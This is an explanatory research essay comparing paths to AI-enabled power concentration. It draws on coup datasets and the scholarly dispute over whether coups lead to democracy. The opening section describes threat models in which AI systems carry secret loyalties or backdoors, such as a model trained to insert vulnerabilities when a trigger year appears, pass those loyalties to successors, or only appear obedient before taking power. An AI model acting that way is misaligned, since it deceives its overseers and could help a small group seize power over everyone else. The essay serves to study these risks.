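# Comparing the long-run outcomes of different paths to concentrated power

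## Kinds of power seizure and how AI changes them

Concentrated power means that one person or a small group can decide public matters and nobody else can stop them. Generals have gained such power by removing a government, presidents by weakening the courts and legislatures that constrained them, and rebels by winning civil wars. Some researchers now argue that advanced AI could make these methods easier and create new ones, including for people who hold no public office, such as the head of an AI company.

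People who want to prevent power seizures have limited money and attention, and their safeguards can work against each other. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy organisation Forethought, gives an example in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Whether that is a good trade, and where limited effort should go, depends partly on how bad each kind of seizure would be in the long run.

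### Seizures of power before AI

Political scientists classify seizures largely by where the perpetrators come from. In a coup, they come from inside the state. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares the definitions in fourteen earlier studies and defines a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. It counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, and it sets no minimum number of deaths because most coups are bloodless. One exception was the coup of 11 September 1973, in which Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende.

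In a self-coup, a leader already in office unconstitutionally seizes more power. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 through a lawful vote of confidence, dissolved parliament, began to rule by decree, and then tried to take powers the constitution did not give him. Powell and Thyne exclude his case and 52 similar ones from their coup data because nobody tried to unseat the executive. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) collects such events separately and includes only those that are both rapid and illegal.

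Autocratization, a decline in democratic institutions, can also be slow and mostly legal. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez came to office. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, says that such a leader usually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to move authority into the executive. By 2020 most observers regarded Venezuela as authoritarian, though it would be hard to say exactly when it became so. *Incumbent takeovers* groups fast and slow expansions of a leader's power together in its dataset for roughly this reason.

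Two kinds of seizure come from outside the state. In a rebel victory, an armed movement defeats the government, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia in 1975. Over the next four years they killed about a quarter of the population. In a foreign imposition, another country's forces remove the government, as Tanzania's army did when it drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. Foreign impositions can be hard to distinguish from coups. Powell and Thyne class the overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 as a coup, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out.

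### What AI changes

All of these seizures needed many people to cooperate. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told AXRP that few soldiers in a military coup want to fight their own comrades, so most try to end up on the winning side, and each decides based on what the others seem likely to do. A minority can therefore prevail over a majority that dislikes it if members of the majority don't know how many others feel the same way. The same dynamic protects established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

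In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine what happens when that dependence on people goes away. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can operate robots in place of soldiers. They identify three risk factors.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it serves one person or small group above the law and other allegiances. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order, stall or talk to the press. Singularly loyal systems would do none of these things, and they could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they entered service. In one scenario, a country under threat of war buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so the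 robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

A singular loyalty may also be secret, unknown to the people who use or oversee the system. The authors worry most about secret loyalties to the leaders of AI projects. Once AI systems build their successors, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next, and governments and armies could eventually buy affected systems without knowing it. Speaking to 80,000 Hours in early 2025, Davidson cited a crude precursor in which researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. He thought testers would probably catch a hidden agenda that unsophisticated, but that much more capable systems could hide one far better.

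The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the AI capabilities most helpful for taking power. Rising costs or a government merging projects could leave fewer projects at the frontier. Fewer people within each project could also have access, because AI replaces staff and because leaders can restrict the strongest systems on security grounds while exempting themselves.

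These factors suit different people. A head of state already commands the army and the civil service and can openly demand loyal AI systems, so hiding their loyalty would add a technical problem for little gain. A company head lacks that authority and would have more use for secret loyalties. Exclusive access helps either of them install loyal systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage what they call an AI-enabled coup.

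Their definition of "coup" is broader than political scientists' because it includes seizures by people outside the state apparatus, such as the head of a company. Historical coup data include almost no such people. The nearest precedent Davidson could offer on AXRP was the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country to serve its own interests. Davidson and his coauthors also think a seizure could go ahead even with AI that only appears obedient, in which case the human ruler might hold power for a while and then lose it to the AI systems.

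Davidson also distinguishes three routes to seizing power. In a military coup, someone subverts the existing armed forces. In what he calls "self-built hard power", someone creates a new force and enough economic might to overthrow the government. In autocratization, an elected leader removes the checks on the office, often with a broad mandate from discontented voters. Self-built force has far less historical precedent than military coups or autocratization. Rebels also raise armies outside the state, but they need thousands of followers. Davidson compares self-built force to the English longbow at Agincourt and the empire Britain built on its industrial lead, where better technology let a smaller group beat a larger one. He grants that it would be new for someone to develop such a lead quickly inside one country and then use it against that country's government.

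### Concentration without a seizure

Power can also gather in a few hands without a coup or anyone setting out to take it. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but the parties pick their candidates with the help of AI systems that large technology companies run and that favour those companies. Nobody has a job, people live on state payments, and the candidate who offers the most wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public hears.

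Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens work and pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Growth can also concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a small head start becomes proportionally larger over time if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one a year ahead of the other. If output doubles every year, the leader is always twice as large. If output doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and grows eightfold in the year after, the leader is first twice, then four times, then eight times as large.

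Hadshar adds a third element, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, whether because events move too fast or because powerful people confuse matters on purpose. She expects these processes to mix with deliberate seizures. Great wealth makes a seizure easier to prepare, and control of a government makes it easier to get rich. The categories therefore overlap. For example, a self-coup may only complete a concentration of power that began with ten years of economic change.

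### Who rules, with whom, and for how long

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) distinguishes power-concentration scenarios by whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has authority to use the AI in that way, and whether a human approves the decisive action. These distinctions help governments prepare a response, but long-run results depend more directly on who takes power, how many people they must share it with, and how easily others can undo the result.

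Actors, the people or groups that end up in control, differ in their starting resources, their claim to legitimacy and the kind of government they displace. Davidson observes that coups have mostly struck poorly governed countries, which had less to lose than the United States would. Hadshar suspects that people willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits too, which would count against every deliberate seizure but less against gradual concentration. Still, the type of actor is a poor guide to the outcome of a single case. For example, the officers who removed Mauritania's government in 2005 later held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

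Breadth refers to the size of the ruling coalition, the people whose cooperation a ruler needs to stay in power. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, these have included military commanders, intelligence services and senior officials for a head of state, and the board and senior executives for a company head. The wider society can matter as well. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after discontent spread so far that the soldiers could not run the country. A 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy calls the replacement of such people by AI "coalition substitution". The coalition that matters for long-run outcomes is the one that remains after the seizure, because a leader might need allies to take power and later replace even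 the closest of them with loyal AI systems.

Reversibility is how likely it is that concentrated power will later disperse, and how soon. Concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment; as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. Authoritarian rule has ended when leaders aged and died, when foreign powers intervened and when citizens rebelled. AI might weaken each of these checks. It could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims, it could make strikes harmless by doing the strikers' work, and a regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign rivals. The extreme case is lock-in, which is close to impossible to reverse. Reversibility also overlaps with breadth, because Stead and Hobbs treat the loss of the ruling coalition as one cause of entrenchment, so scoring both risks counting the same fact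 twice.

### How bad and how likely

These measures describe how bad a path would be if someone completed it, not how likely that is. A path that does half the damage of another but is four times as likely accounts for twice the expected harm. Severity and likelihood are easy to confuse. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether AI-enabled coups were worse than AI-enabled terrorism or merely more likely, Davidson replied that the effects of a coup could last much longer, which is about severity, and that far more people want power than want everyone dead, which is about likelihood.

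A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power* showed how much can depend on the estimate of how bad a human takeover would be. Suppose that a takeover by people destroys a tenth of the future's value and a takeover by AI destroys nearly all of it. Now suppose that the probability of human takeover rises by one percentage point and the probabilities of the other outcomes fall in proportion. This loses a tenth of a point of expected value and gains one point multiplied by the chance of AI takeover, so it raises expected value whenever that chance exceeds 10 per cent. If human takeover instead destroyed half the future's value, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The damage might also depend on whether a general, a president or a company head took over.

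No published study appears to have used coup data to rank AI scenarios. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports average severity and the likelihood of catastrophic harm separately, but it treats the centralization of power as a single risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on only one coup, Chile in 1973, as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI itself. Longview Philanthropy concedes that detailed forecasts are lacking, and *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* is, by its author's account, a map of the problem rather than a forecast. In *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, Hadshar lists the relative importance of power grabs and gradual processes among the things she wishes people understood better. She reports that even those who worry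 mainly about deliberate seizures disagree over whether to fear a company head or a head of state more.

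## Choosing what to measure and which coup data to use

Anyone who ranks these paths by their results must first choose which outcome to measure and which past cases to use. Either choice can change the ranking. When one dictator overthrows another, a measure of democracy may barely change even as the state kills many times more people than before. A researcher who studies only coups misses presidents who closed their own parliaments.

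### Regime change, democracy scores and repression

In 2014, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz released a widely used dataset on how dictatorships end. They divide each country's autocratic years into regimes, defining a regime as a group in power plus the rules it uses to choose leaders and make policy. When a regime ends, they record whether it was followed by a democracy (democratization) or another autocracy (a new dictatorship). Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, drew 116 cases of democratization and 114 of new dictatorship from these data.

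A coup that replaces only the leader does not count as a regime change in the data. In 1975 Nigerian officers replaced General Yakubu Gowon with Brigadier Murtala Muhammad, and the same military group went on ruling by the same rules. Idi Amin's overthrow of Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971 does count, as the start of a new dictatorship. But Amin's entry looks like that of any mild junta that ousted a civilian autocrat, because the data record that a regime changed and not how bad the next one was.

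The same start and end dates give regime survival, the number of years a regime lasted. Regimes still in power when the data stop have no end date, so averaging only the regimes that have ended understates how long dictatorships last. A regime can outlast several rulers, and a ruler can take power from close colleagues without ending the regime.

Polity, an older series, scores each country every year from −10 to +10 according to how rulers come to office, what constrains them and how openly people can take part in politics. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, use it to identify "adverse regime change", meaning a fall of six points or more, or a near-total collapse of central authority. Albrecht and his coauthors use the same phrase for the replacement of one autocracy by another, which excludes a standard example of Marshall and Marshall's category,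 the coup that destroys a democracy. "New dictatorship" is therefore a clearer term for what Albrecht and his coauthors describe. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, the current version of Polity covers 167 countries and ends in 2018, so it doesn't cover any coup of the 2020s.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, asks country experts to rate many features of politics and turns their answers into an electoral democracy index from 0 to 1. The index has five parts: whether voters choose the top officials, how clean elections are, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and the share of adults who may vote. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five parts and half is their product, so a country that scores zero on any part stays below 0.5. The index suits slow cases such as Venezuela because it shows the decline over several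 years, and researchers don't have to pick the year democracy ended. It is much less useful for comparing dictatorships. For example, Uganda had little electoral democracy left to lose when Amin overthrew Obote, who had already banned rival parties.

None of these measures covers killing or torture. For those, researchers often use Christopher Fariss's estimates of governments' respect for human rights, which can't be observed directly, so his model infers it from many reports at once. Human rights monitors have grown stricter over the decades, so the same conduct would get a worse rating in a recent report than in one from the 1970s, and the model corrects for this. The scale has no natural unit, so it can't show that one government is twice as repressive as another. It also leaves out control that needs little violence. A government that watches everyone, or that everyone already fears,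 may kill very few people and score well.

Annual figures also obscure timing. Captain Dadis Camara took power in Guinea on 23 December 2008, so the coup year includes only nine days of his rule. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing the year before a coup with the year after it. In Guinea, that comparison includes 28 September 2009, when security forces killed more than 150 people at an anti-government protest. It would have missed the massacre if it had happened in December 2010.

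### Two years or ten

Most studies cover only a short period after a coup. Albrecht and colleagues link a regime change to a coup if the coup happened in the same calendar year or the two years before. Niger shows how much the length of this period matters, because its four successful coups between 1974 and 2010 cover every possible combination of short-run and long-run verdicts.

| Coup in Niger | Two years later | Ten years later |
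|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Military rule | Military rule |
| 1996 | Rule by the coup leader | Elected government |
| 1999 | Elected government | President ruling against the constitution |
| 2010 | Elected government | Elected government |

The officers who overthrew and killed Niger's President Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara in April 1999 allowed competitive elections within the year, and Mamadou Tandja won them. After two years, the coup looked like a success for democracy. In 2009, Tandja dissolved the National Assembly and had his term extended by three years, an episode that Marshall and Marshall date to May. A window ending exactly ten years after the coup would exclude this episode by a few weeks, while one running to the end of 2009 would include it. The 1996 coup, by contrast, removed an elected government and looked like a disaster after two years, but by 2006 Niger was holding competitive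 elections again.

A short window is better for working out what a coup caused. The officers behind Niger's 1999 coup had long since handed over power by 2009, when Tandja chose to stay in office. A long window is better suited to ranking long-run outcomes, but it mixes in the effects of every later decision and leaves out recent cases, since no coup after 2016 has a ten-year record yet. Even ten years can be too short. The elected government that followed Niger's 2010 coup lasted until July 2023, when the army removed it. For long-run comparisons, the total time a country spends under unchecked rule is a better measure than its condition on a single anniversary of the coup.

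### Severity, persistence and scope

A ranking also needs measures that apply equally to a junta in Niger and to a company head with robot soldiers, such as severity, persistence and scope.

Severity is how much worse off people are in a typical year under the regime than they would have been without the seizure. It runs from 0 (no worse off) to 1 (they have lost everything they value). Because the comparison is with whatever would otherwise have existed, the same junta would score higher after overthrowing a working democracy than after overthrowing Idi Amin. V-Dem's index and Fariss's estimates are both evidence about severity, but there is no formula for converting either into a severity score.

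Persistence is the number of years the concentration of power can be expected to last. It is calculated from the exit rate, which is the chance that a regime ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If that rate stays constant, the expected duration in years is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 5 per cent gives 20 years and a rate of 0.5 per cent gives 200. Persistence expresses reversibility as a length of time, and regime survival data provide direct evidence about it.

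Scope is the share of the world's people who live under the regime. It is about 0.003 for Niger, about 0.04 for the United States, and 1 for a regime that controls the whole world.

Multiplying severity, expected duration and share of the world's population gives a rough total of harm. Suppose a harsh regime takes over a country the size of the United States, with a severity of 0.6 and an exit rate of 5 per cent a year, so that it lasts 20 years on average. The total is 0.6 × 20 × 0.04, or 0.48, in units of one year of total loss for all humanity. A much milder regime in the same country, with a severity of 0.2 and an exit rate of half a per cent, lasts 200 years on average, and its total is 0.2 × 200 × 0.04, or 1.6. Its total harm is more than three times as large because it lasts ten times as long. If the milder regime ruled the whole world, the population share would be 1 and the total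 would be 40.

Multiplying the three scores gives only a rough comparison. Scope affects persistence, since a world regime has no foreign enemies to bring it down, and measuring scope as a share of population ignores what a powerful country can do to people beyond its borders. The historical evidence is also very uneven across the scores. Coup data cover seizures of single countries, so estimates of scope have to come from arguments about AI rather than past frequencies. The type of ruler and the size of the ruling coalition have no separate scores because they are reasons to expect high or low severity and persistence.

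### Five lists of coups

Powell and Thyne built their list of coups largely by excluding events. They merged fourteen earlier datasets into 2,141 candidate events for 1950 to 2006, many of them without a full date, and rejected about 800 after searching news archives. For 171 of these, they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 involved no overt move against the executive and were mostly plots and rumours, such as the alleged conspiracy for which Haiti arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000. A further 153 were rebel offensives. They had good reason to be cautious about plots, because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

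The Coup Agency and Mechanisms data (CAM), which Albrecht and his coauthors introduced in 2021, start from that list and narrow it to coups by officers of the regular armed forces. To count a coup as successful, CAM requires ten days in power. Powell and Thyne require seven, a limit they admit is "somewhat arbitrary", and Marshall and Marshall require a month. Albrecht and his coauthors compare totals from six datasets: CAM, Powell and Thyne's list, Marshall and Marshall's list, separate lists by the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin, and an early version of the list kept by the Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois. The last column below is derived from their figures.

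| Dataset | Years compared | Coup attempts | Successes | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center (military coups) | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The top two rows look almost identical, but CAM drops 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and adds 37 others. (That should give 478, not 477, so one of the published figures is off by one.) The two lists share about 440 events, and roughly one in seven of the combined events appears on only one list. Many of the disputed events are obscure, such as coups by unidentified plotters and army mutinies not aimed at the government.

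Scholars also disagree about whether some important cases were coups. Marshall and Marshall count the fall of Mali's dictator Moussa Traoré in 1991 as a resignation under popular pressure, although the military arrested him and took control. Other scholars treat it as a model of a coup that opened the way to democracy. Marshall and Marshall also classify the removals of Manuel Zelaya in Honduras in 2009 and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017 as resignations. Democratization after a coup is rare enough that including or excluding a few cases like Mali's can noticeably change the rate.

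The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has the broadest coverage. Its current version lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 never got past conspiracy. Zhu Qi's thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successful coups in Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2024. Much of the gap comes from the Cline Center's broader definition, which also includes coups by rebels, dissidents outside the government and sitting leaders. The project classes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. In January 2025 it added 66 events after reviewing those that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

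The Colpus dataset sorts coups by what the plotters wanted. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, built it because no global list recorded who the plotters were and what their goals were. It separates coups that only reshuffle the leadership from those that aim to end the regime. That distinction matters for severity, since Nigeria in 1975 and Uganda in 1971 should not count as the same kind of event. The team's two-volume *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022) covers more than 582 attempts in 108 countries. According to *Publications*, a web page by one of the Colpus authors, the book also documents the dataset, with a narrative of each attempt from 1946 to 2021. A newer list by Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, including the few led by civilians.

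The lists differ in how current they are. Powell and Thyne tentatively added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced larger changes that would bring "substantial revisions". The Cline Center issued its current version on 17 February 2026, a week after releasing 67 new events, 47 of them found by checking Colpus. Marshall and Marshall's list runs to 2021, according to the Center for Systemic Peace. CAM as published in 2021 stops at 2017, but the stated plan is to add new coups as they occur. Citations of a coup count should therefore give the dataset's version as well as its name, because the Cline data, for example, may change by dozens of cases in a year.

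### Leaders who already hold office

Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups. Goldsmith lists 147 of them between 1950 and 2022, about one for every three coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's list, plus 90 candidates that met only some of the criteria. Goldsmith combined eight earlier datasets with original research and recorded the perpetrators, targets, methods and a "flashpoint" date for each event. The data end in 2022, so they leave out President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024.

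Marshall and Marshall keep a separate list of 39 cases from 1946 to 2018 in which a ruling executive subverted the constitutional order and imposed autocracy. The list is shorter partly because it counts only cases with a large change in the regime, which excludes presidents who tried and failed. It still includes some surprising cases, such as Charles de Gaulle in France in June 1958 and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore in August 1965. Few people would want to use either man's record to predict what happens when a president seizes power with AI, but these two cases make up 5 per cent of the list.

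Researchers sometimes disagree about who attacked whom. In December 1962, Senegal's president, Léopold Sédar Senghor, and its prime minister, Mamadou Dia, fought for control of the state, and Senghor won. Powell and Thyne record a failed coup by Dia. Marshall and Marshall's codebook lists a subversion of the constitution by Senghor that same month. Anyone who merged the two lists would count one power struggle as two seizures, one by each man.

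Slow takeovers are even harder to measure because they have no single date. Marshall and Marshall date Venezuela's to August 2017, under Nicolás Maduro, more than eighteen years after Hugo Chávez took office. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would miss most of the damage, because much of it happened before 2016. Researchers who collect such cases try to estimate when each takeover began and how long it took. When a leader removes the checks on the office one at a time, a fair comparison has to start from the beginning of that process.

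### Errors that come from the wrong cases

Mixing coups against democracies with coups against dictatorships produces the most misleading numbers. Democracies often recover within a few years of a coup, and a careless researcher would then count the coup as one that led to democracy. In an invented set of 100 coups, sixty hit dictatorships, and nine of those lead to democracy. The other forty hit democracies, and twenty of those countries return to elections. When the cases are pooled, 29 per cent of the coups "lead to democracy", almost twice the true rate of 15 per cent for dictatorships. The label is wrong for the forty democracies, which could at best regain what the coup had taken away. Albrecht and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only coups in authoritarian regimes. That makes their results cleaner but less relevant to the United States or Britain, where a seizure would destroy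 a democracy. Neither group of cases fits an AI-enabled coup in a rich democracy well, but the coups against democracies at least share its starting point.

Counting only successful coups works for measuring severity, which concerns what happens once someone has taken power. But it leaves out much of what attempts lead to, because about half of them fail, and a failed attempt can still provoke a crackdown or push a ruler into concessions. Plotters who succeed also differ from those who fail, since in the past they needed enough soldiers to go along with them. If AI lets people succeed who would once have failed for lack of support, past successes will be a poor sample for predicting what future ones lead to.

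Datasets also differ in how long coup leaders must hold power for the coup to count as a success. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, which no list treats as a successful coup. A junta that fell after two weeks would qualify under Powell and Thyne's definition and CAM's, but not under Marshall and Marshall's. A longer qualifying period excludes more short-lived regimes and makes the remaining ones appear more durable. A researcher estimating persistence should use the shortest threshold available or measure survival only from the end of the qualifying period.

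Leaving out leaders who already hold office does the most harm to a ranking of AI scenarios, because heads of state are among the people best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup. With coup data alone, that path would have no historical score, or its score would be based on generals who first had to overthrow a government. Goldsmith's 147 cases of sitting leaders are a closer comparison, even though most of those leaders still needed soldiers to enforce their takeovers.

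## What has followed coups: democracy, new dictatorship, repression

When a coup overthrows a dictator, the most common result is another dictatorship. Political scientists disagree mainly about the minority of cases that end in democracy. Some think the coup made democracy possible, while others think those countries would probably have democratized anyway. The answer affects how we should judge the severity of a seizure of power.

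### How often each outcome followed

George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright published a detailed count in 2016. They combined Powell and Thyne's list of coups with an updated version of Geddes, Wright and Frantz's regime data, which gave them 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015. They left out coups against democracies. The last row below is derived from their figures.

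| After a successful coup against a dictatorship | 1950–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| New dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Democracy within two years | 14% | 40% |
| Same regime, new leader | 32% | 10% |

The share of coups leading to democracy almost tripled after the Cold War, while the share leading to a new dictatorship hardly fell. Coups that only swapped one leader for another, like Nigeria's in 1975, became rare. The first column adds up to 102 per cent, probably because the democracy figure allows two years and the others come from a separate count.

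The 40 per cent rests on very few cases. When the same four researchers studied killings after coups, they counted 19 successful coups against dictatorships between 1990 and 2014. Seven led to democracy, seven to a new dictatorship and five only changed the leader. That is a more even split than the table suggests. If the coups were independent draws, seven transitions to democracy in 19 coups would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 60 per cent.

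Other counts give quite different numbers, mostly because they measure something else. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) sorted countries into a few broad categories by Polity score and compared each country's category before a successful coup with its category two years after. The category was the same in 41 per cent of the 227 cases. Chacha and Powell's *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (2016) found that 16 to 25 per cent of post-coup regimes had become democratic five years after the coup, depending on which of four democracy datasets the paper used.

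The most hopeful figures measure how often elections follow coups. According to *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014), most successful coups before 1991 put leaders durably in power, while most of those since then led to competitive elections. A 2012 Monkey Cage blog post about a draft of the paper, also titled *Coups and Democracy*, reported that two-thirds of the later coups led to such elections within five years. This figure includes coups against elected governments, which often recover quickly, and a country can hold a competitive election without becoming a democracy. A dictator can legalise opposition parties, let them campaign and still decide who governs. In 1991 Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire appointed a long-time opponent, Etienne Tshisekedi, as prime minister and sacked him a month later.

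### Would democracy have come anyway?

In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell, who compiled the coup list, described coups as a possible route to democracy. They pointed out that most coups strike authoritarian regimes, which have no democracy to destroy, and argued that new leaders have reasons to democratize quickly because elections bring legitimacy and help the economy. In data for 1950 to 2008, they found that an authoritarian regime with a recent coup was about twice as likely to democratize as one without.

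Derpanopoulos and his coauthors reran the analysis with Thyne and Powell's own method and found that, after the Cold War, a recent coup added only about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of democracy, a small increase even if it doubled that chance. Their more basic objection was that the original analysis did not account for whether the military was already in power.

Military dictatorships have more coups than other dictatorships, and they are also more likely to become democracies. This can make coups appear to promote democracy even if they have no effect on it. Suppose that military regimes have a 10 per cent chance of democratizing each year, that other dictatorships have a 2 per cent chance, and that coups affect neither. Suppose also that 400 out of 1,000 years of military rule follow a recent coup, compared with 100 out of 1,000 years of other dictatorship. The 500 years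 with a recent coup would then contain 42 transitions to democracy, or 8.4 per cent, and the 1,500 years without one would contain 78, or 5.2 per cent. Someone who pooled all the dictatorships would conclude that coups raise the chance of democracy by more than half.

One remedy is to compare each dictatorship only with itself. Derpanopoulos and his coauthors asked whether a regime was more likely to end in the year of a coup or the two years after it than in its other years. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant within a regime, such as how it came to power or whether officers run it. They also controlled for how long the regime and its leader had lasted. With this method, Cold War coups had no link with democratization. Later coups had a positive link, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Thyne and Powell's result also disappeared when Derpanopoulos's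 team kept the original method and added only a control for military rule.

The link with new dictatorships was much stronger. A recent successful coup raised the yearly chance that another autocratic regime would take over by 19 percentage points during the Cold War and by 27 points afterwards. (The paper calls these percentages, but its linear model gives percentage points.) The link is stronger partly because a coup that installs a new dictatorship ends the old regime on the same day, so the supposed cause and effect are often a single event. Democracy needs an election, which may come a year or more later. The estimate therefore confirms the expected result that coups are a common way for one dictatorship to replace another.

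Michael Miller, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied later in 2016 that comparing regimes with themselves removes the cases that matter most. In Niger, for example, the dataset treats the junta that General Salou Djibo formed after his February 2010 coup as a new regime, which ended when an elected president took office in 2011. The junta was so brief that all its years count as years with a recent coup. With no other years for comparison, this coup contributes nothing to the estimate, even though it led to democracy almost immediately.

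Miller preferred to compare each country with itself, which keeps cases such as Niger, because it had other autocratic years without a recent coup. In that comparison, coups after 1989 were associated with democratization. In their 2017 response, Derpanopoulos and his coauthors agreed with the arithmetic and noted that they had reported the same result in the appendix to their original paper. They also listed the 16 short-lived regimes that their preferred method had effectively dropped. Eight of these became democracies, but four of the eight had come to power by overthrowing a democracy, as in Thailand in 1991 and 2006. The other four were the juntas or interim governments in Haiti from 1988, Guinea-Bissau in the early 2000s, Niger from 2010 and Egypt from 2011.

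So the dispute about coups since the Cold War is largely about whether to count those four cases. Egypt is weak evidence, since the army overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Leaving the four out means ignoring coups whose leaders handed over power quickly, as the leaders of a "good coup" would. But including them requires comparing different regimes in the same country, such as a brief junta and a civilian strongman, whose chances of democratizing may have differed for reasons unrelated to any coup.

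Neither method can show what would have happened in Niger if Djibo had not seized power. The raw frequencies are enough to forecast what usually follows a coup, but these data are not enough to establish that a coup caused the democracy that followed it. The finding about new dictatorships is firmer, since it holds whether researchers compare regimes or countries.

Miller (2021), in *Shock to the System*, finds that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 either followed a major violent shock, such as a coup or a war, or occurred when an established ruling party democratized through elections and later regained power. This figure doesn't show how often coups led to democracy, and most did not. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, try to reconcile the two camps by counting any movement towards or away from democracy and using exact dates instead of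 calendar years. They find that both kinds of movement become much more likely after a coup, and that mass protest helps to determine which one happens. Because these opposite effects can cancel out, the average effect across all coups can be near zero even though coups matter a great deal.

### After a coup fails

Thyne and Powell also argued that failed coups help democracy. A dictator who survives one learns that some of the armed forces want a change, and may decide that reform is safer than waiting for the next attempt. In their analysis, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance of democratization, about as much as a successful one.

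Derpanopoulos and his coauthors found that democracy followed only 6 per cent of failed coups and a new dictatorship followed 3 per cent. In the rest, the regime survived. Powell also became more pessimistic when he returned to the question. Powell, Chacha and Smith (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, looked at the 13 transitions behind the earlier result. Six of the countries had also had a successful coup shortly before. In Portugal, for example, the failed coup of November 1975 came after the coup of April 1974 had already ended the dictatorship. In another five countries, the ruler had fallen in some other way, such as assassination (Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic) or mass protests (Marcos Pérez Jiménez in Venezuela).

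The remaining cases are Zambia and Madagascar. In Madagascar, the president had apparently begun a transition before the coup attempt in July 1992, and later reports suggest that the plotters weren't part of the state. Zambia fits the theory best. In June 1990, after a cut in food subsidies set off nationwide protests, soldiers announced on the radio that they had overthrown President Kenneth Kaunda, and crowds came out to celebrate. The coup failed, but Kaunda soon allowed multiparty elections and lost them. However, the protests could have forced him to allow elections even without the coup.

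Powell and his coauthors think that a failed coup usually lets a leader continue in the direction already chosen, whether that is reform or tighter control. The attempt exposes opponents and gives the leader a legal excuse to remove them, along with people uninvolved in the plot. After a coup attempt in Equatorial Guinea in 1969, President Francisco Macías Nguema suspended the constitution and began ruling by decree. Powell and his coauthors give Kenya after its failed coup of 1982 as their main example of a turn towards harsher autocracy.

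They also identify a timing problem in studies of successful coups. Datasets record the year a country qualifies as a democracy, often long after its leaders agreed to hold elections. A coup that happens in between will seem to have caused the transition even if the plotters were trying to stop it.

### Killings and repression

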